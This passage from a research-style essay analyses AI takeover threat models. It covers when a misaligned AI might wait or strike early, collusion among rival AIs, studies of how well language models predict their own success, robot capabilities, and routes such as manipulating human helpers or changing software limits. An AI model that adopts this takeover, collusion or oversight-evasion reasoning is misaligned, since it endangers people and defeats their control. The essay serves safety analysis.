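The exact length of the delay has much less support, and Lifland doesn't defend it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the pace of physical construction might determine the length, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. If so, a secure AI that could build its base in six months would have little reason to wait longer. Lifland also admitted that it might be odd for the AI to be so sure of its control over people and so unsure of its ability to survive without them. The scenario therefore illustrates well why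 an AI might wait, but it is poor evidence that the wait would last two years.

### Ability without a motive

The argument for waiting also assumes that the AI has a motive to take over. Even an attempt that is certain to succeed is worth only r, which is zero if the AI places no value on taking over.

Researchers disagree about whether AIs will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges attempts to prove that they will. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

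Even an AI that wants power might prefer to get it lawfully. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argues that an AI could sell its services, grow rich and buy a huge number of paperclips without fighting anyone. War is destructive and risky, and other AIs would have reasons to resist. Barnett adds that even an easy takeover might not be worth it if compromise offered nearly as much. In Carlsmith's terms, this is an argument that the AI's satisfaction with the alternatives to takeover could be high.

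Another commenter replied that people should also worry about peaceful, legal takeovers. For example, an AI might lobby for permission to build factories whose heat eventually made the planet uninhabitable. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that a strong AI would start a war, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would gain control by trading and lobbying, as Agent-5 mostly does.

### Acting too soon

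A weak AI may lose its chance by waiting. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success today might expect to have no chance at all next year. If it had little to lose by failing, it might try anyway. Lifland thinks the case for breaking away early is strongest for an AI that can't pass its goals on to the next generation and is going to lose either way.

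*Can the AI afford to wait* concludes that the first AI to attempt a takeover might be less capable than people often imagine, perhaps still below human level in many ways. *Preparing for a warning shot* also predicts that frequent retraining could lead to clumsy or partial attempts, which would alert people to the danger.

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would not make this kind of mistake, and that any clear early disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. The two positions are compatible, since weak AIs might give people several warnings even if a superintelligence gave none. Those warnings would help only if people treated a weak AI's failure as evidence about stronger AIs, rather than just fixing the system that failed.

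A failed attempt would also affect any AI still waiting. If it led people to inspect or retrain all their models, q would rise for all of them. A patient AI therefore has to consider the mistakes of less patient ones, which it may be unable to prevent.

Not every AI would do the calculation well. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects some early systems to act too soon and others to wait too long. Another thinks that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would already be fairly rational. If the first commenter is right, the threshold rule will be a poor guide to when the AIs that make the earliest attempts will act.

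Pressure from people could also lead an AI to attempt to gain dominance sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down, so each may have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Replacing AI systems frequently therefore leaves a misaligned AI less time to grow strong, but also gives it a reason to act sooner, with worse odds of success. People would usually be better off facing the weaker attempt, if they could survive it.

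### Rival AIs

OpenBrain's AI can safely wait partly because it has so few competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, changes this by putting two other American companies only one month behind. It also drops the assumption that Agent-4 would let OpenBrain shut it down, and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted.

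In the simplest case, close rivals shorten the wait. If a competitor's AI is about to become just as strong, the leader might lose its whole advantage by waiting a year. The leader's chance of success could even fall over time. Carlsmith points out that a new superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Those AIs might have spent months improving computer security, and they would help to watch over the new one. An AI that had a 60 per cent chance now and expected 40 per cent next year would gain nothing by waiting, even if q were zero. If 60 per cent was below its threshold, it might never make an attempt.

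Rivals could also make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Lifland thinks misaligned AIs from different companies could probably cooperate, but is unsure because that would depend on how similar their goals were. If they cooperated, each would have less to fear from the others and could wait longer. If one rival was aligned with people, Lifland thinks it might help detect the misaligned ones, and a misaligned AI that expected this would have to act sooner or accept a bargain.

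## Do current models know what they can do?

An AI that waits for the right moment to act has to judge its own chances of success, and language models are not yet good at this. How much this weakness protects people depends on the kind of mistakes the models make, because some are easy to correct.

### Overconfidence and discriminatory power

Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's predicted success rate exceeds its actual success rate. Discriminatory power is how well a model's predictions separate the tasks it can do from the tasks it can't. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and solve five.

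| Model | Predictions for the five it solves | Predictions for the five it fails | Average prediction | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% each | 80% each | 85% | 35 points | 1 |
| B | 50% each | 50% each | 50% | none | 0.5 |
| C | 95, 90, 85, 80, 70% | 88, 82, 75, 65, 60% | 79% | 29 points | 0.76 |

Model A is badly overconfident, but it always gives a higher chance of success to the tasks it can do than to those it can't. If it learned to attempt only tasks it rated above 85 per cent, it would never fail. Model B isn't overconfident, but its predictions are useless for choosing between tasks.

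The usual measure of discriminatory power is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If we pick at random one task that the model solves and one that it fails, AUROC is the chance that the model gave the higher prediction to the one it solves, with a tie counting as half. Model C's ten tasks make 25 such pairs, and the model ranks 19 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76.

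An AI could correct a steady bias by lowering all its estimates, but that wouldn't tell it which opportunities were good.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they compared each model's predictions with its results on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They warned each model that failing a task it had expected to solve would have serious consequences. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the whole task before making its prediction.

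Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they separated their successes from their failures better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so part of this trend may be Anthropic catching up with other developers.

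### Learning to turn down bad contracts

The second experiment tested whether models could learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract was a coding task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result of every contract it had accepted.

The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives 2⁹, or 512, sequences, so half the contracts were for unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model with perfect self-knowledge would make 50 cents per contract.

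GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Capability didn't guarantee learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The successful models became more selective without getting much better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Model C in the table shows how this can work. If it accepts every task it rates above 50 per cent, it takes all ten and makes nothing. If it accepts only those it rates above 84 per cent, it takes four, solves three and makes $2, with the same AUROC of 0.76.

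All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even though half the contracts were impossible for them. The models had been instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from following instructions rather than from learning. The test was also easier than ordinary work in one respect, because it left out tasks of medium difficulty, which some models could solve and others couldn't.

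Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of success. Each model kept quite consistently to a threshold, accepting contracts when its estimate was above it and declining them when it was below. The threshold shows how much a model dislikes losing. A model that declines anything below 80 per cent is treating a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one. Every model was risk-averse to some degree.

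On this evidence, the models made poor decisions because their estimates were wrong, not because they reasoned badly about risk. If so, better estimates would quickly lead to better decisions. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same short reply. A model that has just written "90 per cent" is probably more likely to write "yes" next. An agent partway through a long task may never state an estimate.

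### Losing track during longer tasks

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent has to fix a real problem in existing software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and a call could run a command or a short program, for example. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

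In most cases, the models' predictions did not improve as they learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first step for only four of the ten models.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. It rose because the models quickly became confident on tasks they were going to solve, and fell as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they were going to fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than models that didn't, so the lack of reasoning in the first two experiments probably doesn't explain the poor results there.

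Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found the same problem in newer models in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro and asked agents for predictions before, during and after the work. Before the work, the agent making the prediction could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, an agent built on the same model reviewed the finished solution.

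| Model | Actual success | Predicted after review | AUROC before work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The 73 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex is therefore a judgement of completed work, not a forecast. Forecasts could be even worse. Gemini's average prediction before starting was 99 per cent. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, despite having less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success at the start because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting.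 The reviewing agent saw a tidy solution and put the chance at 82 per cent, but the solution failed.

Claude's confidence fell as it worked, from an average estimate of 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters. This looks like the opposite of what the Sonnet models did, but the estimates fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts, so the doubt was hardly more useful than the Sonnet models' optimism.

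Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. It also seemed to make Claude better at telling successes from failures, raising AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction called Platt scaling worked far better. Platt scaling uses past results to convert a model's stated confidence into a realistic probability. It cut the average gap between GPT's confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to 0.01, but it doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC stays at 0.58.

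A misaligned AI with a record of its own results could make the same correction, so its overconfidence is weak protection against it. Its difficulty in telling good opportunities from bad ones would hinder it more.

### Having the information and not using it

An AI may also fail to act on what it knows about itself. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight developers. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects. The models then worked as agents on tasks that combined two subjects, and could answer alone, use a tool or ask for human review. Wang counted how often a model answered alone in one of its weak subjects and was wrong.

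| What the model had | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about its record | 60% |
| Its own scores | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51% |
| An outside system that enforced limits based on the scores | 14% |

Telling the models where they were weak made no difference. Telling them to act on that information helped a little, but they improved a lot only when another system decided for them when to hand over a task. Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because a model can't fail on its own at a task it has to hand over. About 39 per cent of the handovers were unnecessary.

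Wang concludes that models have partial self-knowledge but fail to use it. The experiment provides better evidence for the failure than for the self-knowledge. The scores came from Wang's tests rather than the models' own judgement, and the main measure of self-knowledge compares a model's accuracy under two question formats, which doesn't measure confidence.

The result seems to conflict with the contract experiment, in which decisions closely followed estimates. The reason may be that a model bidding on a contract had just stated its chance of success at one particular task, with a known reward and penalty, whereas Wang's agents had general scores for whole subjects and had to work out when those scores were relevant. A misaligned AI could have the same difficulty if it knew its general strengths but had to recognise an opportunity to use them while doing other work.

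### Predicting behaviour and running time

A model might be able to predict what it will do even if it can't predict whether it will succeed. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. They compared each prediction with what the model did over several runs.

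Even strong models made mistakes when predicting their own behaviour on simple tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a school arithmetic problem and predicted that a short misleading addition wouldn't change their answer. With the addition, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in nine trials out of ten and Gemini in all ten. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts used them.

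Zeng and colleagues compared each model's predictions about its own behaviour with those of a dummy predictor that knew only how the model usually behaved. If a model changes its answer in 5 per cent of cases, for example, always predicting no change is right 95 per cent of the time. Most models did somewhat better than the dummy predictor, but the best general models were not always the best at predicting themselves.

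Coding agents are also poor at predicting how long a task will take them. They usually overestimate, especially on short tasks, and Claude Fable 5, a newer model, makes the same mistake. Their guesses seem to reflect how long such work takes in general rather than their own speed. Their estimates are much better after they finish, mostly because they can read the timestamps their tools leave. An AI whose plan depended on timing could therefore use a clock to make up for its poor sense of time, but the clock wouldn't help it predict how long a task it had never tried would take.

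### Evidence of hidden self-knowledge

A model might have better information about its abilities than its answers suggest. As it reads a question, it turns the text into patterns of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to recognise patterns that tend to come before correct answers. In *No Answer Needed*, which Barkan and colleagues cite, Cencerrado and colleagues predict a model's accuracy from its activations when it has seen only the question. If a probe can do this, the model must contain information about its chances of being right before it starts to answer.

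That information may be about the question rather than the model, since a hard question is hard for most models. An AI could still use it to decide when to act. But a successful probe shows only that researchers can read the signal, not that the model uses it. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* describes a probe that improved a model's decisions about when to use tools, but only because an outside system read the signal and intervened. It also reports that models have particular trouble predicting difficulty on hard or unfamiliar tasks, which is where an AI attempting something unprecedented would most need accurate predictions.

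Stronger evidence would come from a model that predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, because this would suggest that it has access to information outsiders don't. Binder and colleagues (2024) looked for such an advantage in *Looking Inward* and concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no consistent advantage. A Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, apparently because Qwen was more capable overall. One other pair of models showed an advantage on one type of question, so the effect may be real in some cases but isn't reliable.

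The source of an AI's self-knowledge matters little for predicting whether it will succeed at a task. An AI might forecast its performance very well without introspection if it knew how language models generally behave and had read its own test results. A capable outside model with the same information could predict the AI's performance about as well as the AI itself could.

There is better evidence that models can sometimes detect changes in their own activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected about 11 per cent of the injections, with no false alarms. After the researchers weakened the model's trained tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64 per cent, with false alarms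 in 7 per cent of the trials without an injection.

Models lacked the ability to notice a planted concept before post-training, when developers later shape a model's behaviour, and certain kinds of post-training produced it. The jump from 11 to 64 per cent suggests that a model's ordinary answers can greatly understate what it can detect. This is a reason to distrust modest self-reports, but it doesn't show that models have hidden knowledge of their own abilities, because noticing a planted concept is very different from knowing whether a plan will work.

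*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models' behavior instead of their self-reports. In a text-based game, characters see objects move between containers, but the characters sometimes leave the room. A player should give up half a point to ask a teammate what is in a container if something might have moved while the player was outside, but not if the player saw everything.

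None of the 28 models tested did clearly better than chance at noticing its own ignorance when it had to act immediately, even though the most recent ones matched people at working out what other characters knew. When the models could write out their reasoning first, several recent ones also matched people at working out what they themselves knew. The ten human players, a small sample, found this task about as easy as the others. So current models seem able to work out what they don't know from a written description of events, but don't reliably notice it without writing out their reasoning.

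Reasoning helped much more here than it did with the coding forecasts. The player has every fact it needs to work out what it knows, but nothing in the description of a software bug shows whether a particular model can fix it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also finds that recent models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge, but how well they do so depends on whether a question requires facts or reasoning, and on whether it is multiple choice. An AI might therefore be good at judging whether it knows a password but poor at judging whether it can carry out a plan.

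### What the tests leave out

Most of the direct evidence on how well models predict their own success comes from programming, which suits these experiments because an automatic test can show whether a solution works. But fixing a bug doesn't involve an opponent. In a confrontation, an AI would have to predict how people would respond to its actions, and they might change their plans when they noticed what it was doing.

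None of the experiments involved a physical task. A robot's chance of lifting a crate depends on its grip, its balance and the condition of its motors, and its chance of overpowering someone also depends on what that person does. A language model's mistakes about Python code are a poor guide to how well an AI in a robot would judge these chances. It might do better, because it could practise the same movement thousands of times, or worse, because small changes in the surroundings could matter a lot.

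The models in these studies are also out of date. The newest that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues tested only slightly newer ones. Zeng and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but mainly tested predictions of behaviour. None of them tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 tends to rate its finished programs lower than they score on tests, which hints that overconfidence is no longer universal. But asking a model how well it did may suggest to it that something went wrong, and rating finished work is different from predicting success beforehand.

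The tasks are also short. Kaddour and colleagues' agents worked for up to about 15 minutes at a time, whereas current agents often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Longer work gives an agent more chances to detect that it is failing, but also more time to persist with a bad approach.

The results are harder to judge because Barkan and colleagues didn't test human programmers on the same tasks. They cite Cash and colleagues, who found that language models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which trivia and drawing questions they would get right. People can carry out ambitious plans despite imperfect self-knowledge, and an AI might be able to as well.

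### Why self-knowledge could improve quickly

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to predict failure. Suppose it earns 1 point for solving a task and nothing for failing or declining. It should then attempt every task, even one it has only a 1 per cent chance of solving, and overconfidence doesn't lower its score. *Metacognition in LLMs* lists other likely causes of overconfidence, including training on human preferences and data in which failure and uncertainty rarely appear.

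Developers could change this by rewarding accurate predictions directly. One common rule is:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a model has a 35 per cent chance of success, it scores 0.63 on average by predicting 73 per cent and 0.77 by predicting 35 per cent. Its average score is highest when it predicts its true chance. Every coding task with an automatic test could provide this kind of training. Kaddour and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that already adds rewards for accurate confidence.

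Zeng and colleagues show that related training can work on a small scale. They rewarded three open models for correctly predicting their own behaviour, and all three improved. For the Llama model, this took only about 1,100 to 1,300 examples for each type of question. Some of the improvement carried over to question types that the model hadn't trained on.

Long tasks could encourage self-knowledge even if nobody rewarded agents for predicting their own performance. Suppose an agent has eight hours to solve a problem and starts with an approach that can't work. If it realises this after one hour, it has seven hours left to try something else. An agent trained only to finish the job would do better if it learned to recognise when it was failing. On a short task, this skill would save very little time. Companies also have a commercial reason to want agents that ask for help before wasting a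 day of expensive computing.

It is far from certain that training on long tasks would have this effect. A day-long task produces only one final result to learn from, although the agent could make many predictions along the way. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that long reasoning can make a model's self-assessment worse even while it improves its answers. The Sonnet models' growing overconfidence during coding tasks also suggests that better performance doesn't automatically bring better judgement. Deliberate training on predictions is more likely to bring rapid improvement, and developers have good reasons to try it, because an agent that knows when to stop is safer and more useful.

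An AI that can accurately predict how well it will code might still be unable to judge whether it could take over. Wang found that a model's accuracy in a subject was only weakly correlated with how confidently it behaved on tasks that required that subject without naming it (about 0.02 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When a question openly combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent while its accuracy was below 54 per cent. A takeover would combine many more skills, and an AI would have no previous attempts to learn from about how well those skills worked together.

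## What a fast, strong robot body adds

A robot can already run faster than any person. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing in August, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. According to SBS, the winning robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds.

### A humanoid compared with a person

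Robots have beaten people in other athletic events. In the table, the track times come from Live Science, the high jump from Fortune (2026) and the half-marathon from The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The lifting figure comes from Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024) and is for the first version of Apollo, a factory humanoid from the American company Apptronik.

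| Test | Humanoid | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 9.58 seconds (world record) |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds (world record) |
| Half-marathon | 50 minutes 26 seconds | 57 minutes 20 seconds (world record) |
| High jump | 2.88 metres, standing | 2.45 metres, with a run-up (world record) |
| Lifting | 25 kilograms | Many adults manage this, and champion weightlifters lift over 200 |

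The figures come from several machines, so no robot in the table has shown all these abilities. The lifting figure is two years old, and newer humanoids may be stronger. Industrial robot arms can lift far more, but they are bolted to the floor.

humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*, citing AP, reports that several of the sprinters, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line. Some of the machines gave off sparks, and almost all of them left on stretchers. The short run-off may explain some of the crashes. The barrier stood only several metres past the line, and a robot running at 12 metres a second needs about 9 metres to stop even if its feet grip like rubber on dry ground. But a person who ran into a padded mat would usually get up and walk away.

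A record also doesn't prove that an AI was in control. SBS reports that just over 40 per cent of the events in Beijing required robots to operate fully autonomously. The half-marathon winner ran without remote control, but another robot of the same model, steered by a person, finished two minutes sooner.

Reaction time depends on which part of the robot is reacting. A person takes about a fifth of a second to respond to something unexpected. The program that keeps a legged robot upright may send the motors a new command 50 times a second, or ten commands in the time a person takes to react. Large language models can't yet send commands that fast. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at this rate. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

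A robot works better when the language model decides where its hand should go and a simpler, faster program moves the joints. An AI planning a fight would then have to predict both how good its plan was and how well the other program would carry it out.

None of these results includes battery life or time between repairs, which would matter more than top speed in all but the shortest conflicts. Fortune cites experts who say humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research.

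### What AI can do with a body

Using hands is harder for robots than running. The best-known recent success is a test by Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), an Apollo 2 humanoid picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into the right containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. One AI model tracked the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

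This was a proof of concept with brackets, which don't try to escape or resist. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line was moving. If the 96 per cent is the success rate for each bracket, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about 66 per cent of the time (0.96 to the tenth power). *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that even a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

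However, 宋 reports that Apptronik's chief executive said the model improved markedly after only a few weeks of extra training and performed only slightly worse when the robot moved to the real production line. If that is typical, teaching a humanoid a new factory job takes weeks.

The same model's success rate on other tasks varies a lot. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. Its predecessor failed every attempt at the toolbox and dustpan tasks in the same comparison.

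General-purpose language models can now also control robots, although their developers built them mainly for other work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 final attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

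The skills behind that total were uneven. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and every model could walk to a goal without bumping a package. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The test also leaves out most of what makes real robots unreliable, such as worn joints and overheating motors, and none of the ten tasks involves a person trying to stop the robot.

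Models score lower in tests on real machines, but their scores are rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF has a benchmark of 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months before. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

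Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same trend across many benchmarks. On its measure, the best system's relative ability grew more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

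The XDOF benchmark was the same both times, so most of the improvement on it probably came from software. If software is the main limit, an update could make a robot that is clumsy today much more capable without any change to its hardware. Hardware still sets some limits. Rachman and colleagues stress that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones.

### One strong robot

A robot can injure someone without any plan. Shah (2026), in *They're coming for our bodies*, mentions a humanoid that kicked a child in the stomach at an amusement park in China. A misaligned AI controlling a robot as fast as the Beijing sprinters could do much worse to the people nearby before anyone stopped it.

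But the robot's advantage would be local. At 12 metres a second, it needs almost a minute and a half to cover a kilometre, while a phone call can warn people there at once. They can lock doors, drive away, or come back in larger numbers with weapons. The robot would also have to win every encounter. With a 95 per cent chance each time, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of winning 50 in a row. Its battery would also be running down, and nobody would be willing to repair the robot.

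Winning every fight would give a robot no authority over people it could not reach. Governments, banks and armies would keep operating without obeying it.

One robot could do far more harm if it were near something dangerous. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety research lab called Convergent Robotics, give the example of a laboratory automation system that makes and releases a hazardous substance. This danger depends on what the robot has access to and has little to do with speed or strength, since a slow, weak arm with the same access could do the same damage.

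### A fleet running the same model

Many robots controlled by one AI would be a different kind of threat, and how serious it would be depends first on how many there are. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that a forecast for 2026 is about 82,000, or roughly one for every 100,000 people on Earth. Factories also have about 5 million industrial robots, but most of these are fixed in place and do a single job, such as spray-painting cars. The numbers could be very different in a few years if robots came to build more robots.

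Shared control makes a fleet more dangerous than the same number of separate machines. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of behaving dangerously on a given day. If the faults are independent, about ten robots misbehave each day, in different places, and people learn to deal with them. If the fault lies in a model that all the robots share, all 10,000 misbehave together on about one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same, but only the simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people responding.

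A fleet of robots would also let an AI learn its own abilities faster. If 10,000 of them each tried a task once a day, the AI would get 10,000 results daily.

Alt and colleagues are especially worried about robots in armies. A coup needs willing soldiers, and this need has often protected governments. If machines did most of the soldiers' work, the number of people who had to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top. Alt and colleagues have human plotters in mind, but an AI that controlled the machines might need nobody's agreement. This route to dominance seems more plausible than robots fighting their way out of warehouses, because military robots would already have weapons and a place in the chain of command.

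But fleets need constant upkeep. People had to carry the sprinters off the track in Beijing. If each of 82,000 humanoids worked 20 hours a day and needed one repair for every 1,000 hours of work, the fleet would need about 1,640 repairs a day, plus spare parts. If people refused to do this work and the robots couldn't repair one another, half the fleet would be out of action in less than two months. The repair rate is invented, and a tougher robot would last longer, but any fleet that depends on human mechanics has this weakness.

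People might not want to refuse. Alt and colleagues expect businesses to redesign workplaces around what machines do well, as warehouses and ports have begun to do, while workers forget how to do the jobs. They compare this to how planners rebuilt cities around cars and now struggle to change them back. An AI that controlled machines people couldn't do without would have a lot of power even if every robot were weak and slow. But this dependence takes years to develop, so it does little to support the fear that an AI could gain dominance within weeks.

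### An AI without a body

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think a superintelligence would need robots of its own. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. For everything else, it can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. An AI could also take over other people's robots, or companies might voluntarily put it in charge of theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

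They point out that AI already influences what people do. When OpenAI withdrew the chatbot model GPT-4o, many users demanded its return, although the model had not tried to recruit them. Text from a language model also led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These examples show that people can become loyal to an AI and that AI-written text can bring them to a place. They are much weaker evidence that AI could get people to work for months on something that would harm them, since going to a parade takes little effort and the crowd expected to enjoy it.

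Alt and colleagues observe that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". Any person it relies on might refuse, make a mistake, or tell someone about a strange request. People also work at human speed, which limits how quickly the AI can carry out even a brilliant plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this. A helper doesn't have to know whom the work is for, and most people who follow instructions at work never see the whole plan. A few helpers might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, but dominance requires more. An AI that wanted to survive and stay in control would need electricity, spare parts and new chips for years afterwards, and those take the work of millions of people. The need for human hands might therefore not stop a bodiless AI from doing terrible harm, but it is much more likely to keep the AI dependent on people for some time.

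Even for an AI that was already superintelligent, the main benefit of robots would be workers who never refuse, never ask questions and don't depend on human society to survive. The AI could find ways to hurt people without robots, but it couldn't easily get such workers elsewhere.

### Limits on force and speed

One way to protect people from a robot is to make it too slow or too weak to do serious damage. The energy of a moving body rises with the square of its speed, so a robot that runs into someone at 14 metres a second has 100 times the energy it would have at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace. Small motors and low gears limit a robot whatever the AI wants, but a limit set only in software can be changed, and a misaligned AI might change it.

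Such limits make robots less useful, since a machine too weak to hurt a person is also too weak to lift one out of bed. The limits also don't prevent harm that involves no force. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which it could do slowly and gently.

Existing safety standards have the same gap. Alt and colleagues say these standards treat safety as a mechanical problem and aim to prevent collisions above a critical force. Since most useful tasks require a robot to touch things, most robots that do them still have to work behind fences or similar barriers. Such barriers suit a factory arm but not a humanoid that makes beds in a care home. The European Union's AI Act classes most advanced robots as high-risk and requires oversight, monitoring and robustness, but according to Alt and colleagues, no good technical ways to meet these requirements exist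 yet.

### Stop buttons and falling robots

Humanoids also complicate the most familiar safeguard, the emergency stop. The button can safely cut power to an industrial arm because the arm is bolted down and brakes hold it in place. A robot on two legs stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The first Apollo weighed 73 kilograms, about as much as an adult, and a care robot might be carrying hot coffee when it fell.

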